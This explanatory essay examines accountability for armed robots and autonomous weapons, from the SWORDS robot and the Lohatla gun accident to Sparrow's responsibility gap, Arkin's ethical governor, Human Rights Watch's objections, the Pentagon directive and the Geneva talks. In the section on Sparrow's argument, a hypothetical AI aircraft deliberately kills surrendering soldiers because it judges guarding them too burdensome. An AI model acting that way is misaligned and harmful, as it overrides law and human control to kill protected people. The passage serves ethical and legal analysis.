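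Lawyers should have reviewed the SWORDS robot before it reached Iraq. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires countries that join it to determine whether international law would forbid a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined, but the Pentagon has required its own legal reviews since 1974. SWORDS was probably an easy case, because infantry already carried the same machine gun and a person still fired it. The main question would have been whether the operator could aim it well enough. But a review cannot settle whether a particular shot is lawful, and the reviewers work for the government that wants the weapon.

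At the gate, the operator has to distinguish fighters from civilians. Soldiers may attack enemy fighters, but they may attack civilians only while those civilians take a direct part in the fighting. They may not attack anyone who has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight, and if they are unsure whether someone is a civilian, they must treat that person as one. The operator therefore has to judge whether the man is carrying a rifle or a length of pipe. Shay thought the robot made this harder, because its camera had a narrower view and lower resolution than the human eye. Concrete and steel also weakened the radio signal, so in a town the operator had to stay within a few dozen yards and watch for danger nearby. But an operator behind a wall can wait longer than a sentry standing in front of the man.

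If the man is a gunman, the operator still has to consider the people behind him. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. A single rifle shot might be lawful where a burst from a machine gun would not be. Lin and colleagues describe proportionality as using no more force than the goal requires, but that is a different limit, because even the smallest shell that can destroy a sniper's position might kill a family next door.

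Rules of engagement are a commander's orders about when troops may fire. They can be stricter than the law but cannot permit what it forbids. For example, they might forbid aimed fire at a man at a gate until he raises a weapon. They might also require a shouted warning, which someone else would have to give if the robot had no loudspeaker.

Earlier versions of the armed robot SWORDS had sometimes spun out of control. Lemonodor's blog post *SWORDS* (2007) describes the safeguards that engineers then added. The operator had to complete a three-part arming process, the robot ignored commands that arrived late, and a kill switch could shut it down. Ignoring late commands was sensible, because a gunman might have dropped his rifle by the time a delayed command to fire arrived.

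The protection a human operator provides depends on how careful that person is. In a 2006 Army survey of 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines in Iraq, about 10 percent admitted mistreating civilians or damaging their property, and fewer than half agreed that troops should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. Shay concluded that commanders should not give these troops a weapon that distanced them further from the results of their actions. Lin and colleagues used the same survey to argue for developing autonomous robots, which engineers could program to obey the law. The survey does not directly support either conclusion, because it did not measure whether distance makes soldiers more careless or whether a robot would behave better.

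A commander is criminally responsible for subordinates' crimes if he or she knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. If the operator murdered the man at the gate and the commander covered it up, both could stand trial. But this doctrine would not apply if the gun fired because of a loose wire, since no subordinate would have committed a crime. The commander might still be personally at fault for using a robot with a known defect.

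### The failures in Iraq and South Africa

SWORDS, an armed ground robot, once had a loose wire. In April 2008 Kevin Fahey, the Army executive in charge of ground combat systems, told a robotics conference that the robot's gun had started to move when nobody intended it to. The Register's *US war robots in Iraq 'turned guns' on fleshy comrades* (2008) used this to report that the robots had aimed at American soldiers almost as soon as they arrived, but the article's quotation from Fahey supports only the claim that the gun moved.

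Danger Room's *Armed Robots Still in Iraq, But Grounded (Updated)* (2008) reported a less dramatic explanation from the manufacturer, Foster-Miller. A spokeswoman listed three occasions when the robot moved without a command, all before it passed its safety certification in 2006. In one case a wire had come loose, and in another a soldered joint had broken, so the company duplicated the wiring and the solder. In the third, testers left the robot on a 45-degree slope for two and a half hours. Its motor began to overheat, so the robot switched it off and slid downhill.

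The company had an obvious interest in this account, and Fahey's statements are hard to reconcile. He told Danger Room that the robots were still deployed, but according to Magnuson, he told the conference that technical concerns had halted their use and that "everybody lost confidence in it". Both statements can be true if the robots stayed in Iraq behind sandbags, where Magnuson found them. Fahey also said that the Army had developed SWORDS under an urgent request, without thorough engineering. The Army authorised 80 more but never sought the money to buy them. No account shows that the gun fired by itself or that the robot hurt anyone.

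On 12 October 2007, a twin-barrelled 35-millimetre anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers during an exercise at the Lohatla training centre in South Africa. The next day, the Mail & Guardian's *Female officer tried to stop deadly cannon* (2007) described a "computerised" gun that swung wildly and fired hundreds of shells until its magazine was empty. ITWeb reported that the defence force was looking into a possible software fault.

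*M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (Lekota, 2007), the defence minister's statement to parliament, describes a much shorter event. Eight guns in a row, 20 metres apart, were firing at targets on the ground. The gun at the right-hand end jammed, and technicians repaired it. When its crew resumed firing, it swung left towards the other guns and one barrel fired 15 to 20 shells in under a second. Nine people died and 15 were injured, up from 14 injured in early reports. The guns had an electric mode, in which a computer kept the barrels within set boundaries, but the crews were using the manual mode, in which they aimed the barrels and clamped them in place.

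Semono (2008), in *Lekota*, reported the findings of a military board of inquiry three months later. A connection between the hand-operated aiming mechanism and the gearbox that turns the gun had broken. A pin had already failed on a similar gun in another country, but the manufacturer had not told South Africa. Ten of the army's 48 guns had sheared pins.

*Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) reports that the military and police investigations also ruled out human negligence. Richard Young, who ran a defence technology company, disagreed. He believed nobody had put in place the end-stops that keep the gun from turning beyond a set arc. Outsiders could not easily settle the matter because the government withheld the full report. The Mail & Guardian's *Row brews over Lohatla shooting report* (2008) covered the opposition's complaints, and Politicsweb's *RELEASE LOHATLHA REPORT* shows the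 same party still asking for the report under a later minister.

End-stops work like the steel blocks that limit a factory robot's arm. If Young was right, the missing safeguard was one of the simplest available. Either way, the accident is poor evidence about weapons that choose their own targets. Lin and colleagues nevertheless called the gun a "semi-autonomous robotic cannon" eleven months after the inquiry had blamed a mechanical part.

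### Sparrow's argument that nobody is to blame

In *Killer Robots*, the Australian philosopher Sparrow (2007) considered weapons far more capable than SWORDS. He imagined an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has detected that they want to surrender but has calculated, for example, that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asked who should be charged when the aircraft does it.

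Sparrow's argument starts from the claim that in a just war, somebody must be able to answer for the deaths. Otherwise, he argued, an army treats its enemies like vermin, and their relatives cannot find out who decided to kill them or why. He accepted that every war includes accidents for which nobody is to blame, but he objected to weapons that typically make it impossible to hold anyone responsible.

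Blaming the programmers would be fair if they had been careless, but they may have warned the army that the machine could attack the wrong targets. A machine that learns from experience may also make choices its programmers did not predict or encourage. Sparrow compared programmers to parents, whom nobody holds responsible for what their children do after leaving home.

The commanding officer is a more natural person to hold responsible. An officer who orders artillery fire accepts that some shells will miss, and is responsible for the people they kill. Sparrow thought the same might be true of an officer who used a weapon that was merely unpredictable. But armies want autonomous weapons because they can select targets, and if the machine really makes the choice, the officer's orders influence that choice but don't determine it. Sparrow concluded that punishing the officer would then be unfair.

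The only remaining candidate for blame is the machine itself. Sparrow argued that punishment has to make the offender suffer, in a way that would move other people to sympathy and oblige them to make amends if the offender proved innocent. No robot in use or planned could suffer like this. If engineers ever built one that could, its destruction would matter as much as a soldier's death, so there would be little point in sending it to war instead of a soldier.

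Sparrow compared such robots to child soldiers, who act too independently for a commander to control them fully but are too young to bear the blame. He conceded that requiring a person to approve every attack would avoid the problem for a while, and the manager of the US Army's main robotics programme had assured him that a person would do so. But Sparrow expected air combat to become too fast for human decisions, and enemies to jam the radio links that human control depends on. Even a pilot who makes the final decision may be relying on a computer to identify the target.

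Sparrow's argument was not directed against the weapons of 2007, which he considered similar to other long-range weapons that can go astray. The problem he raised resembles Matthias's responsibility gap, but it is harder to resolve through compensation, because Sparrow wanted someone to be responsible for the decision to kill.

### The reply in the Navy report

In their 2008 report for the US Navy, Lin and colleagues replied that a robot can choose its methods without choosing its aims, which they called a "slave morality". The robot's program could change as it learned better ways to complete its mission, except for the part containing the laws of war and the rules of engagement. Such a robot would break the rules only by mistake, so it would remain a tool, and the commander who chose to use it would be responsible for what it did. If someone had deliberately misprogrammed the robot, or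 it had a manufacturing fault that the commander did not know about, the programmer or manufacturer would be responsible instead.

A fixed ban on killing prisoners, if it works, would stop the aircraft Sparrow described from killing prisoners it judged too burdensome to guard. But fixing a robot's aims doesn't make its perception predictable, so a robot that follows the ban can still kill prisoners because it fails to recognise that they are surrendering.

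Suppose tests show that a robot mistakes one surrendering soldier in 500 for a threat, and a commander sends it to a front where 1,000 soldiers are likely to surrender. The commander should expect about two wrongful deaths, though nobody can know which soldiers will die. It is fair to hold the commander responsible for accepting that risk, as with artillery. But if the robot keeps learning in the field, its error rate may be one in 50 a month later, and the commander has no reliable figure to base a decision on.

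Lin and colleagues acknowledged much of this elsewhere in their report. They wrote that nobody can predict with reasonable certainty what a learning robot will learn, since engineers who could predict this would simply program it in. They recommended long and realistic testing, starting well away from people, but admitted that tests could not reveal every flaw in millions of lines of code. They also thought that automatically blaming the commander might be too simple if, for example, a procurement officer had approved a poorly tested robot. They raised the case of a robot that detects children inside a house and refuses an order to attack it. It is unclear who would be responsible for the consequences.

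Their reply therefore solves only part of Sparrow's problem. It works for a robot that stops learning before its final tests. If the robot learns during use, the commander can be at fault for deploying a machine whose behaviour nobody knows. That fault is serious, but closer to recklessness than to ordering the murder of prisoners.

Other philosophers tried to assign responsibility in advance. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggested that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility for whatever the robots did. A general who had accepted this responsibility would have good reason to insist on thorough testing. But agreeing to take the blame doesn't make someone guilty, and a court might reasonably hesitate to imprison a person merely for having agreed. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*,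 argued that the military chain of command could solve the problem, since it already distributes responsibility among its members.

### Singer's proposals

In *Wired for War* (2009), Peter Singer wanted the makers of military robots to face criminal charges as well as lawsuits. He thought a fine paid by the company's insurer was not an adequate punishment if a programmer's mistake destroyed a village.

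Companies would take the threat of prison seriously, but it is hard to apply fairly to ordinary mistakes. Lin and colleagues pointed out that teams write these programs and no member knows an entire program. Criminal charges would make more sense against a company that knew of a dangerous fault and hid it from its customers.

Singer applied the law on dogs to commanders. Prosecutors may charge a pit bull's owner who trained it badly or left it where it could easily hurt children, even though the owner does not control whom it bites. A commander could similarly be guilty of sending a robot into a crowded market without proper precautions. This comparison suits learning machines better than most, because it bases guilt on decisions that people controlled. Its weakness is that people know roughly what a pit bull might do, but a commander may be among the first to use a new robot and so may not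 know what to expect.

### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, wanted to stop robots from committing war crimes in the first place. In *Governing Lethal Behavior*, a 2007 technical report, he proposed an "ethical governor", a program that would stand between a robot's ordinary control software and its weapon. It would work roughly like this:

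1. The control software proposes to attack a target.
2. The governor compares the proposal with coded prohibitions from the laws of war, such as the ban on attacking people who have surrendered. If the attack would violate any of them, the governor blocks it.
3. It checks whether the mission's rules of engagement require an attack on this target. If they do not, the robot holds its fire.
4. It estimates the harm to civilians and looks for a weapon or firing position that would reduce it. If the harm would still be excessive, it blocks the attack.

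Under Arkin's proposal, a robot does not fire unless it has a positive reason to. He also proposed a component modelled on guilt, which would restrict the robot's weapons after it caused more harm than expected, and another that would make clear to operators what they were taking responsibility for.

Arkin promised only that a robot would behave better than human soldiers, not that it would be perfect. A soldier guarding a gate may shoot an approaching man out of fear, but a robot does not have to protect itself, so it can wait until the man raises a rifle. Lin and colleagues found this persuasive because some versions of just-war theory require soldiers to accept extra danger to spare civilians, which people are understandably reluctant to do.

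Writing the governor's rules is easier than obtaining the information they require. At the gate, it would need data on whether the man was a fighter, what he was carrying and how many civilians were behind him, as well as a number for the military advantage of killing him. Lin and colleagues asked whether an army may kill five civilians to reach one high-ranking enemy, and noted that nobody had quantified such limits precisely. Shay wrote in 2010 that Arkin's work was still theoretical and that no existing control system could apply concepts such as "enemy combatant".

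### The objections of Sharkey and Human Rights Watch

Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, thought the decisive problem was that robots' inputs did not let them reliably tell fighters from civilians. The law gave programmers little help, because the 1977 treaty defines civilians mainly as people who are not combatants. One Navy engineer had suggested letting robots attack only weapons, not the people holding them. Sharkey replied that if a little girl pointed her ice cream at a robot, the robot might mistake it for a weapon.

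Lin and colleagues answered that a frightened soldier might also shoot a child who ran round a corner after a ball, and saw no reason to hold robots to a higher standard. That standard is fair, but nobody had measured how often soldiers or robots would make the mistake. Robot errors can also spread further, because a fault in recognition software is in every robot that uses it, while a soldier's misjudgement is usually his own. Today's vision systems would usually recognise the ice cream, but judging whether an armed man intends to fight or give up is still much harder.

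The difficulty of judging people's intentions was central to the case for banning autonomous weapons made by the campaigning organisation Human Rights Watch. Its 2012 report, *Losing Humanity*, written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, describes a mother running after two children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. The soldier can understand her fear and see that the children are harmless, but an autonomous weapon might detect only two armed people and a third running towards it.

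Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) examined who could be held criminally responsible for an armed robot's actions. Command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate that the commander failed to prevent or punish, and a robot cannot commit one because it cannot form intent. Even without that obstacle, the commander might not know enough about the software to foresee an attack, or might not have time to stop it. Courts could convict an operator who deliberately used the robot to commit a crime, but probably not one whose robot did something unexpected.

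Victims would also have trouble suing. American law protects the armed forces from claims over policy decisions, wartime combat and acts abroad. It also protects manufacturers that followed government specifications and did not mislead the military, so product liability law would seldom help. Human Rights Watch considered a scheme that would pay victims without proof of fault, but did not accept it as a substitute for punishment.

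These immunities are a real obstacle, but a family bombed by a piloted aircraft would face most of them too. The argument about command responsibility is stronger because it concerns a doctrine designed for human subordinates. But it does not by itself require a ban, because governments could make it a crime to deploy an autonomous weapon recklessly. Such a law would cover a commander who used a badly tested robot, though not one who had taken every reasonable precaution.

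Supporters of autonomous weapons suggested using them only where there were no civilians. Lin and colleagues discussed limiting them to "kill boxes", areas of heavy fighting from which civilians had presumably fled. Human Rights Watch doubted that armies would keep to such limits. Supporters of cluster bombs had defended them as lawful against a military target in an empty desert, but even generally responsible armed forces later used them widely in populated areas. This is the organisation's best argument for a ban, because it rests on what armies did with an earlier weapon rather than on a prediction about what software can never do.

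### The Pentagon's directive

On 21 November 2012, two days after *Losing Humanity* appeared, the US Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. The directive defines these as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by a human operator. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

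The required human judgement could consist of deciding where and when to switch the weapon on, so a person need not approve each attack. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, and the weapons must also pass legal reviews. The 2012 text exempted some systems from the senior review, including supervised defences against sudden attacks, as long as they did not select people as targets. The usual example is the Navy's Phalanx gun, which can shoot down incoming missiles without waiting for human approval. SWORDS would not have needed the senior review either, since its operator chose every target.

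The directive addresses several problems that commentators had raised. If a semi-autonomous weapon loses its radio link, it must not select new targets by itself. If a weapon's behaviour changes, for example because it has learned, the military must test it again. This requirement removes much of the weakness in Lin and colleagues' reply to Sparrow, provided that the tests resemble real fighting. But the deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review for an urgent military need, and SWORDS had been sent to Iraq without thorough engineering in response to an urgent request.

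The department revised the directive in January 2023. The new version keeps the senior reviews and the phrase about human judgement, and adds the department's principles for the ethical use of AI. It also exempts supervised systems that defend uncrewed vehicles against attacking equipment. The directive remains an internal policy, which the department can change without asking Congress, and it does not bind other countries.

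### The talks in Geneva

Countries have discussed common rules at United Nations meetings in Geneva for 13 years. The talks take place under a 1980 convention on conventional weapons. Its members normally decide by consensus, so a few opponents can block an agreement. Human Rights Watch and its allies wanted a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons, while several military powers preferred to rely on existing law.

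On 21 November 2026, governments at the conference agreed to start developing international rules. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026) reports that experts have two years to draft a text. The governments did not decide whether the rules will be legally binding. The United States had proposed taking five years to reach a non-binding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules.
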